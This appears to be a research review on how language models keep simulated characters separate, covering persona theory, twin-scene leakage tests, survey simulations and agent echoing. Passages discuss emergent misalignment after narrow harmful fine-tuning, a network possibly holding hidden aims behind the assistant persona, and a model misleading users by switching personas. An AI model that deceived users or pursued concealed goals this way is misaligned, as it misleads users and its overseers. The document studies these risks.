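# How well language models keep simulated characters separate

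## What it means for a model to keep its characters apart

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a run of words, it computes a probability for every possible next word; a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. One network can generate the words of many characters, such as the helpful assistant of a chat service, a role that a user assigns, the cast of a story or the inhabitants of a simulated town. In this report, a *character* is any speaker or agent whose words and choices a language model generates. Its *persona* is its profile of traits, knowledge, values and manner, whether set by a prompt or by training.

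Because the same network produces all of these characters, one character can show knowledge, traits or habits that belong to another. This is *leakage* if nothing in the story or the instructions explains it. For example, a guard in a game might repeat a conversation he couldn't have heard, or a pirate might end a threat by offering further help, as an AI assistant would. Leakage matters to anyone who builds a game around secrets or simulates a crowd to learn how news spreads. It also matters to developers of AI assistants, who need to know whether training a model on one character will change the character that talks to the public.

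### How one network plays many parts

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) expresses the network's task as a conditional probability, P(next word | all the words so far). The first stage of training, called pre-training, adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, until its predictions fit a vast collection of human writing. A network that has only been through pre-training is called a *base model*.

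The text a language model trains on has many authors, and a good guess about who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model can infer from a text the properties of a person likely to have produced it, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences then shape what it generates. Predicting fiction requires such inferences about several people at once. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a passage, written with the help of a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the passage well, a model has to track what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. Training on stories therefore already teaches a model, to some degree, to keep characters apart.

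*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), supplied the usual terms for this picture. The network is a simulator and the characters are its simulacra, much as the laws of physics govern people and rocks but are neither. Several simulacra can act in one scene with opposite aims, and none of them is the network. Shanahan and his co-authors add that the network does not settle on a character in advance. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies just as well. Like those replies, a persona in a prompt rules out many characters but still leaves many possible, and something else has to determine the details it doesn't specify.

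A developer can turn a base model into a chat partner without further training. A program alternates the user's text with the model's, and a hidden preamble describes the model's character, so the most likely continuation is what that character would reply. Commercial developers then add *post-training*, in which they train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This produces the *default assistant* (some papers write "the Assistant"), the character a chat model plays when nobody has assigned it another.

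A *system prompt*, a block of instructions at the start of a conversation, can still make a model play a different character. So can *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, even if none of the examples show the character speaking. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this.

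A prompt changes only the text the network receives, and only for one conversation. Training can affect every character in every later conversation, because they all depend on the weights it changes.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published their account in February 2026. They do not claim it is original, and they name Andreas, janus and Shanahan among their predecessors. They add an explicit statement of what post-training does to the repertoire of characters.

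Marks and colleagues set it out in four steps. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about the Assistant: it might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Post-training then updates this distribution, with each training example as evidence. If the example shows the Assistant giving reply *y* to input *x*, hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and the others lose it. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

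P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona).

The result is still a distribution, so chance and context affect which version of the Assistant a user meets. To predict how the finished model will behave, one should ask what the Assistant, as the network models it, would do. This suggests a possible explanation for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. On this reading, a reply that sabotages a user's code is evidence that the speaker is malicious.

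Some evidence supports the idea that post-training selects from an existing stock. *Persona vectors* are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a character or a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pre-training still changed how strongly the fully post-trained model expressed a trait. But post-trained models also contain a few features with no counterpart in the base model, many of them related to refusals and the chat format. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only the update above.

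They also acknowledge that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and that the Assistant need not be one coherent persona in all contexts. They add that the simulation can be clumsy or stop altogether. For example, when a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with a long stretch of Python code, as if the message had come from the middle of a program.

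The largest open question is whether the Assistant accounts for all of the model's behavior. On one view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, it is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no goals, so any goals belong to the characters it simulates. Between these is the possibility of a "router", a simple learned mechanism that picks which persona speaks. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would still mislead the user, even though no character lies. There might even be an intermediate persona, such as an actor who plays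 the Assistant or an implied author with plans for the plot.

These views explain leakage differently. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the user's side of a chat, it tends to have coin flips come out in the way that spares the assistant a harmful task. On the operating-system view, this could be what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become generally stronger in everything the network writes. The network itself could also have acquired the preference, as the shoggoth view would suggest. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence is enough to choose between the two explanations.

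Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public summary, cautions that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less persona-like. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a sharper objection to *the persona selection model*, arguing that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. If fine-tuning on insecure code had left a model harmless elsewhere, the theory's defenders could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. The commenter wanted predictions made in advance. A co-author replied that the code looked egregious, and cited a cleaner case in which a model that learned archaic bird names began to answer other questions as if it lived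 in the nineteenth century. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to explain away. The objection still matters for separation between characters. The theory says a trait might pass from one character to another because of what it implies about the speaker, but it doesn't quantify how far the trait will spread. Measuring that takes experiments, which need a criterion for when characters count as separate.

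### A working test of separation

The test proposed here comes from no single paper. Take two characters, A and B. Hold fixed B's persona and everything B could have observed. Change only A's persona or A's secrets, and ask whether B's behaviour changes. If the two are separate, then

P(B's action | B's persona, B's observations, A's secret) = P(B's action | B's persona, B's observations, another secret for A),

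whichever two secrets one tries. The equation compares probabilities because a model may word its reply differently on every run. Computer security has a rule of the same shape: what a user without clearance sees must not depend on what the cleared users type.

The way models work does not guarantee this equality. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which replays novels and scripts with model-played characters, represents the whole cast as one policy, conditioned each time on the acting character's persona and the history so far. In many systems, that history includes more than the character has witnessed.

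Suppose one model plays a thief, an innkeeper and a constable in a village inn around 1790. Its input includes a note that the thief has hidden stolen silver under the floor of the mill, which no other character knows. A second version of the scene is identical except that the silver is in the chapel roof. The experimenter scripts the thief's spoken lines and uses the same ones in both versions. If the model wrote them, the thief might speak differently in each version, and the constable could legitimately react to that. When the constable decides where to search, he might pick the mill in 60 of 100 runs when the silver is there, and in 15 of 100 when it is in the chapel. Some of those choices are guesses, because mills make good hiding places. The difference of 45 percentage points is the effect of the thief's secret on the constable's choice, even though the constable had no way of learning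 it.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, built 480 scenes this way, each with a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. A reply counts as evidence of leakage if it names the hidden fact from its own scene and as evidence against leakage if it names the twin's, so guesses cancel out across the pair.

A constable who ignored everything around him would pass the test, so it needs a positive control in which the thief confesses aloud and the constable should go where the thief says. Zhang includes such controls and reports the share of replies that use the fact as "permitted use". *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) makes the same point about preferences. Simulated people whose personas switch from cautious to daring should keep their taste in phone cases, but a model that ignored the word "daring" would also keep it unchanged. The experimenters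 therefore also check that the daring personas choose riskier sales regions.

To test whether traits leak between characters, the experimenter changes the thief's description from timid to brazen but keeps the lines the innkeeper can hear the same. If the model keeps the two characters apart, the innkeeper should be no bolder than before.

The test has to change for the default assistant, which has no entry in the cast list to rewrite. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues remove a character's persona at a chosen moment, keep its name, location and factual memories, and compare what the model does with and without the persona. If the two actions match, the persona may have contributed nothing to that choice, although it may also happen to fit what the model would have done anyway. For effects that arise in training, the natural comparison is between two copies of a model whose training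 data differ only in what character A does.

### What crosses, in which direction, and by what channel

Knowledge, traits or manner can leak between two played characters, from the default assistant into a role, or from a role back into the assistant. The inn has an example of each.

| | Character to character | Assistant to character | Character to assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The constable heads for the mill | The constable of 1790 asks for fingerprints | The assistant later lists the invented mill as a real landmark |
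| Traits | The innkeeper turns greedy when the thief's hidden description does | The thief hands back the silver because theft is wrong | The assistant starts to deceive its user |
| Manner | The constable uses slang he has never heard | The thief plans the burglary in tidy bullet points | The assistant swears the thief's favourite oath |

Knowledge can leak into a character even when no one else is in the scene. A model playing a constable in 1790 might mention fingerprints because it draws on its general knowledge, which it may use freely as the assistant but not as the constable.

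The channel through which information leaks matters most to anyone trying to stop the leak. The first channel is a *shared context*, in which the input the model uses to write a character's lines also contains text that the character must not know. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how such text can affect those lines. For each word it processes, the network stores "keys", which work as an index, and "values", which hold the information. At each later word it forms a query, matches it against the stored keys and mixes in the values that fit. In Llama 3 70B, a model of moderate size, the prediction at position 101 draws on 64,000 of these links, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers to 100 earlier positions. The mechanism has no built-in partition between speakers, so the network must have learned to keep the contents of the thief's note out of the constable's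 lines. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between personas, found biographical details of one speaker in the other's turns when only one side had received them.

A builder can stop information from passing between characters through the context by giving each character a separate call to the model, with only that character's information in it. The characters still share the model's weights. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that the model HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups. The default assistant's policy blocked the role even though no other character was in the context.

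The last channel is a *training update*, in which a developer changes the weights to alter one character and other characters change too. One example is emergent misalignment. Another is story imprinting, in which a trait passes from story characters in the training data to the default assistant. Separate calls don't prevent this, because the weights have already changed before anyone writes a prompt.

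### Near neighbours of leakage

Characters in a scene are supposed to affect one another, and this *legitimate influence* can look like a leak. Suppose the innkeeper hears the thief mutter about a millstone and tells the constable, who goes to the mill and finds the silver. The constable may have reasoned from the millstone, or the hidden note may have influenced him. The twin scene distinguishes these cases by keeping the muttering the same and moving the silver to the chapel. A constable who relies on what he heard will still go to the mill, and he passes the test even though the silver isn't there.

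*Homogenisation* means that characters differ less than their personas call for, usually because all of them draw on the same model defaults. If the innkeeper and the constable both come out patient and fond of compromise, neither has necessarily taken these traits from the other, and changing the thief will not alter them. Whether they have taken the traits from the assistant depends on the personas. If the constable's description does not mention his temper, the model has filled a gap, and "leakage" is too strong a word. But if it calls him vindictive, his patience has come from somewhere else, most likely the default assistant.

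*Drift* is a gradual change in a character over a conversation, with no change in its instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) uses "persona drift" for cases where a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is uncharacteristic of its usual persona. The term doesn't specify a cause, so drift can overlap with leakage. If a constable grows crooked over sixty exchanges with a thief, he may have done so with any partner, or the thief's arguments may have persuaded him, as can happen in a story. A long conversation with an honest innkeeper tests the first explanation. To test the second, the experimenter keeps every word the thief said and changes only his private description. If the constable's corruption changes with the description, the thief's arguments cannot be the whole cause.

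A *plain factual error* does not come from another character. Shanahan and his co-authors imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which therefore names France, the 2018 winners, as reigning champions. That answer is a mistake if the model is speaking as an assistant in 2023, but correct if it is playing a character who lives in 2019. If a newer model made that character name Argentina, the answer would be a leak, although it is true today. The source of a character's ignorance can be harder to identify. When someone in a story states that water boils at 50 °C, an example from Marks and colleagues, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. An experimenter can ask the model the same question outside the story. If the default assistant answers 100 °C, the model had the right figure and the mistake probably belongs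 to the character. If it also answers 50 °C, the model's own ignorance is the more likely cause.

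## Characters who know what they should not

A simulated character can know too much because of the model's input or its training. A constable might head for the mill because the input includes a thief's note he hasn't read, or ask for fingerprints in a story set before police used them because the model learned about them in training. A program can keep the note out of the input, but it can't remove facts from the model's weights.

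The two failures also call for different experiments. To test whether a character uses a secret it shouldn't know, a researcher can write twin scenes that differ only in the secret. A model's general knowledge stays the same from one run to the next, so a researcher studying it needs another way to estimate how a character without that knowledge would behave.

### One writer or several

The easiest way to simulate a conversation is to have one model write all of it, but then that model has access to every character's private information. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how much this changes the result. They used Sotopia, a collection of 40 characters and 90 social situations in which each character has a private goal, such as paying only $80 for a chair on sale for $100.

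In "script" mode, one model saw both characters' profiles and goals and wrote the whole conversation at once. In "agents" mode, each character had a separate agent that saw only that character's information, and the two agents took turns. A third mode, "mindreaders", kept the separate agents but showed each one the other's goals and secrets. The researchers ran 450 simulations per mode with each of two models, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

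| | Agents | Mindreaders | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

In script mode, one writer controls both characters and knows both sides' secrets. The mindreaders, separate agents who know each other's secrets, help to distinguish the two effects. Knowing the secrets accounts for 0.50 of GPT-3.5's 1.49-point gain and 0.81 of Mixtral's 0.91. The rest comes from having a single writer. When the characters haggled over a price, 94% of scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of conversations between separate agents. A writer who controls both sides can make them agree, which is closer to homogenisation than to a leak of knowledge.

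Leaked knowledge shows more clearly when two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In one script, after a little small talk, Donovan asks Benjamin whether he knows Jacob. Jacob is the last of five friends on Donovan's list, and the only one who is also on Benjamin's. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script, but 39% of the way through a conversation between separate agents. Any one script could be a lucky guess, since there was no matching scene with a different shared friend, but the separate agents had the same chance of guessing right.

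Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and ran it as separate agents. Its overall score rose to 7.93, but it now closed 93% of sales, so it had probably learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate. It barely improved at finding mutual friends. One fine-tuned agent immediately asked about Chris and later about Demetrius, but the other character knew neither of them. The agent had learned from the scripts to name one friend early, but it lacked the hidden knowledge that made this work in the scripts.

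Published studies did not always report which mode they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, to find out how it produced its conversations. The first version used something close to script mode.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are several generations old, but the distinction has held up, and later work has refined it. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (2025) compared writing a group conversation in one pass with writing it turn by turn. The turn-by-turn versions followed instructions more reliably and were more coherent and less repetitive. That is a reason to avoid one-pass scripts even when no character has a secret. But writing turn by turn doesn't protect secrets, because the model can still have access to every character's secrets at each turn.

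Separate agents can also leak information if the software connecting them sends it to the wrong agents. Sotopia originally sent one shared observation to all agents on each turn. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) points out that once a third agent joins, this design delivers content to agents who should not see it. Its version builds a separate observation for each agent, so a direct message reaches only its named recipients.

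When secrets don't leak, an agent has to work out what its partner wants. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tested this with negotiations in which the hidden states had exact answers, and found that agents could sound fluent while failing to infer those states. A reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether an agent has understood its partner. This makes leakage easy to miss in a simulation, because characters with access to each other's secrets may just seem socially skilled.

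### When the model can read what the character can't hear

Many games and simulations call the model separately for each character but include the full state of the scene in each call, with labels for who can perceive what. Zhang used the twin scenes described earlier to test whether models follow those labels. In the main experiment, someone speaks near a character, and a companion who missed the words asks the character what was said. The model's input includes the words and a record that the character could not hear them or does not know the language.

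The score, "net use", is the percentage of replies that name the hidden fact minus the percentage that name the twin's, so 100 means every reply names the hidden fact. The 11 open-weight models averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear.

Most of these models understood the scene. When Zhang asked them out of character whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 were right for at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes they got right, net use was still 68 points. In one reply, the character complained that he couldn't understand a word, then said the speech was something about the parking lot.

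The leak also affected what characters did. A second experiment covered hidden actions and private messages as well as speech, and in some scenes the character had to choose between two places to search. Moving the hidden fact from one place to the other raised the share of characters who searched the second place by 49 to 63 percentage points, depending on how the fact was hidden.

Five of six proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. They used the same information in about 99% of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so they weren't just being evasive. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character spoke, but that figure fell to 3 when the model reasoned more before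 each reply.

A developer who tests one prompt and finds no leak can't assume that a redesigned prompt will be safe. Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record. Changing only the character sheet raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 9 to 68, and changing several features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 21.

### Foreign facts in ANIMASK

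*ANIMASK* gives each character a separate prompt with its own persona card, so one might expect characters to know few of each other's secrets. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the first of five interviews with each character by asking about a private fact from another character's card. A judge model then decided whether the answer showed that the character knew the fact.

The number of characters who knew a fact they should not have ranged from 6 of 74 with Gemini 3.7 Flash to 11 of 75 with Qwen3.7-Plus. Across all six models, the total was 51 of 444, or about 11%. Human annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, and a majority of them agreed with the judge on 88. The counts are therefore a fair guide to how often this happened, but we can't tell from them how the characters learned the facts.

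A character's own card is one likely source of knowledge the character should not have. Cards can include a list headed "You do not know", and the software puts the whole card into every prompt. For example, the list for Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter, includes the fact that a woman named Yola drinks white wine mixed with fruit every morning. The prompt therefore contains the secret along with the label saying Sela doesn't know it. Zhang's scenes were similar, and there a label beside the forbidden text often failed to keep it out of the reply.

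The interview question can also reveal part of the answer. For example, Sela is asked what happens when you put wine and fruit into the magic mug. She shouldn't know the answer, but she can learn from the question that somebody might put them in it.

The characters may have learned some of these facts legitimately. They act and speak before the first interview, and their prompts include a history of the action, so one of them may have told another a secret. The judge is supposed to excuse facts that a character knows from its own card or from events it took part in, but it is given only the fact, the character's card entries, the question and the answer. Without a transcript, it could not have checked whether Yola had told Sela about the wine during the story.

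The models had probably not memorized the facts from the original stories, because the researchers used recent magazine fiction and unpublished scripts and tested every model for signs of memorization. The 11% rate is therefore good evidence that separate prompts don't guarantee separate knowledge, but weak evidence about how often a character knows a secret that its prompt omits entirely. Running the interviews again without the "You do not know" lists would show how much of the problem the lists cause.

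### Knowledge that comes with the model

A carefully built prompt can't remove knowledge from a model. *Staying In Character* (2026) describes a memory system that retrieves only facts a book's character could plausibly know, but a model that learned a famous novel's ending in training still has that ending in its weights.

Characters who know what they should not are a particular problem in simulated surveys, in which a model answers as hundreds of imaginary respondents. If a respondent has never heard of a food supplement, her opinion of it should not depend on what the model knows about it. But an opinion has no correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether the model's knowledge has influenced hers. Asking her whether she knows the product doesn't resolve this, because the same model writes that answer too.

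In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired each real product with an invented one whose name looked similar. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a source of fibre, with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented name that one of the tested models reported recognising. The same simulated person then rated both products from 1 to 7. If the simulated person responds as someone who knows nothing about either product, the two ratings should be about the same.

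The analysis used 178 real items, from supplements and household chemicals to companies and civic organisations. For 88 of them the documented facts were favourable, and for 90 they were unfavourable. Five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families supplied the ratings. The researchers established the person's ignorance in three ways, and in each case favourable real items scored higher than their invented twins:

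| How the researchers established ignorance | Real item minus twin (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The prompt states that the person has never heard of the item | +0.32 (0.24 to 0.41) |
| The person first denies knowing the item, then rates it | +0.39 (0.31 to 0.48) |
| The person rates the item, then denies knowing it | +0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) |

The gap appeared in all five models, and 72 of the 88 favourable items scored higher than their twins when the prompt stated that the character did not know them. In a separate test of 24 real items with the same instruction, two of the models were each asked 96 questions and never claimed to know an item. A researcher who relied on these denials would have concluded that the instruction worked.

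For unfavourable items, the average gap was close to zero (+0.08) because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. Household chemicals and food additives scored 0.36 points below their twins, while companies and civic organisations scored 0.44 points above theirs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question may explain the difference. A question about a chemical's safety is directly about its documented hazard, but a question about buying from a company is not directly about its record, so the respondent may prefer a company that sounds real.

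They separate these influences with a little algebra. Let *F* be the boost an item gets from seeming familiar, whatever the facts about it, and *S* the shift caused by the facts, upwards for good ones and downwards for bad ones. Then

gap for favourable items = *F* + *S*

gap for unfavourable items = *F* − *S*

so *F* is half the sum of the two gaps and *S* is half their difference. For chemicals and additives, *F* is 0.02 and *S* is 0.38, so almost all of the effect follows the facts. For companies and organisations, *F* is 0.34 and *S* is −0.10, so familiarity dominates. This assumes that good and bad facts have equally strong effects and that familiarity helps both kinds of item equally. The researchers also chose the grouping after seeing the near-zero average, so it needs a fresh test.

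The invented names are the weakest part of the design. A real person who knew nothing about either product might still prefer a name that sounds like a real word, or avoid one that sounds like a poison. The names do carry such hints, because twins of favourable items scored 0.79 points higher than twins of unfavourable ones when the models rated them without any persona. The study had no human respondents, so it can't show how large the gap would be for people who are truly ignorant. It does show that telling a model to ignore an item isn't enough to make it treat the item like an unknown one.

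*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of facts rather than opinions, using 40 historical and contemporary characters, real and fictional, from five cultural regions. Some questions concern things invented after a character's time, and others concern people from outside the character's world. The benchmark tests two abilities separately. In the first set of questions, the character must say whether it knows of something, and the correct answer is no. In the second, it must answer a factual question about that thing by picking from five choices, one of which is to decline. For example, a sixteenth-century admiral should deny having heard of smartphones and decline to explain how a touchscreen works.

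| Model | Recognises the limit (%) | Declines to answer (%) | Recognises the limit but answers anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 |

In every model, answering despite recognising the limit was more common than failing at both steps. Such an answer may be wrong, however, in which case it leaks no knowledge. Han and colleagues therefore examined cases where the model recognised that a person was outside the character's world but still chose the true answer. They then had the model play that person and asked for a fact about them. Five of the six models answered correctly in 78% to 100% of these cases, which suggests that they had known the answer rather than guessed it.

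GPT-5.5 gave 519 such true answers and GPT-4o gave only 60, although GPT-4o declined far less often. Most of GPT-4o's out-of-bounds answers about people from other worlds must therefore have been false. A character who makes up an answer breaks the rules of the role but does not reveal any of the model's knowledge.

The two sets of questions ran in separate conversations, so the results do not show that a model will state a limit and then break it within the same conversation. The multiple-choice format may also encourage a model to treat the question as an exam. Even so, the results resemble what Zhang found with overheard speech, in that models often correctly identify the limits of a character's knowledge but still write the character as knowing more.

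### Does learning to predict text encourage leakage?

One explanation is that ordinary writing teaches models to do this. The argument has four steps:

1. Writers leave out most irrelevant details. If a story mentions a gun on the wall, someone will probably fire it, a principle known as Chekhov's gun.
2. A model in training can use everything on the page to predict the next word, including things the next speaker doesn't know.
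3. Hidden details therefore help it predict what an uninformed character will say, and training rewards it for using them.
4. The habit carries over to role-play and simulations, where characters are supposed to act only on what they know.

A language model can sometimes predict what a character will say without keeping track of what each character believes. Suppose Alice announces that she is going to bake a cake and goes to the kitchen. Bob suddenly feels guilty about the omelette he had for breakfast, and Alice opens the fridge. In real life, what she says next depends on what she expects to find and what she sees, and Bob's guilt has no effect on it. In a story, his guilt strongly suggests that the eggs are gone and that Alice is about to be surprised, so a model can use it to predict her words.

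The possible reward has an exact size. Let *L* be a character's next line, *O* everything about the character and what she has observed, and *S* a hidden fact. The most a model can reduce its average prediction error by using *S* as well as *O* is the conditional mutual information

I(*L*; *S* | *O*),

which measures how much *S* reveals about *L* to someone who already knows *O*. If people speak only from what they know, it is zero. In fiction it can be greater than zero, because the author knows *S* and may let it shape the scene.

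The cake example isn't quite a leak, however. Bob's omelette used up the eggs, and Alice can see the empty shelf, so she can be surprised without knowing what he ate. A better test would use what she says on the way to the kitchen, before she can see the shelf. If she worries aloud about the eggs more often when Bob has had an omelette than when he has had toast, she is using information she couldn't have.

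The argument also applies to training an assistant. If trainers reward confident answers and penalise "I don't know", a model may learn that whenever it has the answer, the character it is playing has it too. That would explain why a simulated historical figure answers questions about the modern world. Developers know about this problem, and some train their models to admit ignorance, but a model that learns to do this as the assistant may not do it when playing other characters.

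The main objection is that predicting text also rewards a model for tracking who knows what, as in the story of Linda and David. A model that had the detective name the murderer in chapter two would predict most crime novels badly. Training text also includes letters, interviews and arguments between real people, where no author knows what everyone is thinking. A base model has learned from far more speakers than any actor could study, so it may be very good at keeping characters separate.

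Both claims can be true. Training rewards a model for writing characters the way authors do, and authors mostly keep their characters ignorant but sometimes let them hint at what only the author knows. We would therefore expect small leaks, such as Alice mentioning eggs at a suspiciously convenient moment. But most of the open-weight models Zhang tested regularly have a character repeat what was said in a language he doesn't speak, which we would not expect from such training.

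Zhang suggests that fiction may still be responsible, because stories often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters fail to notice. Models would then have learned to continue a scene with full knowledge of it. To test this, Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the author of the scene. Net use was 76 and 81 points for the two kinds of forbidden speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play. The similar results fit the idea that both tasks draw on the same habit, but they don't show that the habit came from fiction.

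The habit of answering questions could be just as important. Characters revealed the hidden fact more often when the companion asked what had been said (82 points) than what to do next (50 points). A chat model's training strongly favours answering direct questions, which may lead it to ignore the limits on what its character is supposed to know.

Some results support the objection. In Zhang's main test, the best proprietary models almost never leak but still use the information their characters are allowed to have, so models can learn to separate what a character may use from what it may not. However, getting better at prediction does not seem to be enough for a model to learn this. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use of forbidden information rose from 14 points in a model with 0.8 billion weights to 83 in one with 9 billion, although the smallest models may leak less only because they use less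 of what they read.

A more direct test would run the same twin scenes on a base model and on the chat model built from it. If the base model leaks, the training text is probably the cause, but if only the chat model leaks, post-training is more likely.

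## Characters who grow alike

Two characters can keep their secrets from each other and still end up with much the same personality. One may copy the other's manner, opinions or aims as they talk, or both may revert to the model's defaults, which is the usual cause of homogenisation. An experimenter can separate these causes by keeping the characters apart. If the innkeeper and the constable fill in a questionnaire the same way without having met, neither has copied the other. If they grow alike only after talking, one may have copied the other, but both may also have drifted back to the model's defaults over a long conversation.

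### The customer who becomes the hotel

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme form of copying, in which an agent abandons its assigned role and speaks as if it had its partner's. One agent played a customer seeking a hotel room, a car or factory supplies, and the other played the seller. Each had its own instructions, software tools and private scoring rules. A hotel customer, for example, gained a point for every dollar it saved on a budget of $150. The agents shared only their messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer with three versions of the seller and ran more than 2,500 conversations.

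In one of these, a customer played by Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a room for $140, and the hotel's agent confirmed the booking for "Mr. Smith". The customer then confirmed the booking back to the hotel, called the agent Mr. Smith and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

To distinguish echoing from agreement, the researchers had GPT-4o read each completed conversation along with a description of both roles and look for messages that only the other side should have written. However much a customer compromised, it was not echoing as long as it spoke as a buyer. For example, a customer played by Claude Sonnet 4 did not count as echoing when it said that $170 was stretching its budget, haggled, and happily took the same room with breakfast included for $175.

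Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of 150 conversations. However, the measured rate of echoing depends on which model is the judge. On a comparison sample, GPT-4o classified 28% of conversations as echoing, while GPT-4.1 classified 46%. The differences between the tested models are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

| Model playing the customer | Completed conversations with echoing |
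|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on what was for sale |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| Llama 3.1 | 11.5% (8 billion weights), 9.1% (70 billion) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for caution about model judges. Models were shown two lines of dialogue and asked which of four or five characters had spoken the second. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, and people were right 90.8%. But the test included only examples that a strong model had found hard. GPT-4o had an easier task in the hotel conversations, because it was told who was speaking and a guest has little reason to welcome anyone to the hotel.

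Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and other models in 37.7%, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests was not enough to prevent echoing either. On average, echoing began around the eighth turn, so a short test could miss it. The analysis covered only conversations that ended in a sale, so a test that only checked for a completed sale would also miss the echoing.

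### Is it really copying?

In all three markets, customers echoed more often than sellers did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this happens because chat models mostly play the service provider in training. A customer who starts to sound like a hotel clerk might therefore be copying the clerk or returning to the default assistant, whose job is much the same.

Their transcripts contain signs of both. The customer who called the hotel's agent Mr. Smith was repeating words it had just received. But in a conversation about supplies, the seller said it had no details of the battery cells that the customer wanted, and the customer, played by OpenAI's o3, replied with a sales proposal offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. The seller had made no such offer, so the customer could have copied only the role of seller. Pairing the customer with someone who doesn't provide a service, such as another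 customer, would help tell the two explanations apart. If it still turned into a clerk, the assistant's habits would be the better explanation.

Part of the problem may simply be that agents lose track of which lines in the conversation are their own, since the same line belongs to "me" for one agent and "my partner" for the other. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) tested this with simulated clients who brought their problems to an adviser. In one version, the client received the conversation so far in a standard format with role labels. In the other, software first relabelled every line as the client's own or its partner's. The personas, models and wording of past messages stayed the same.

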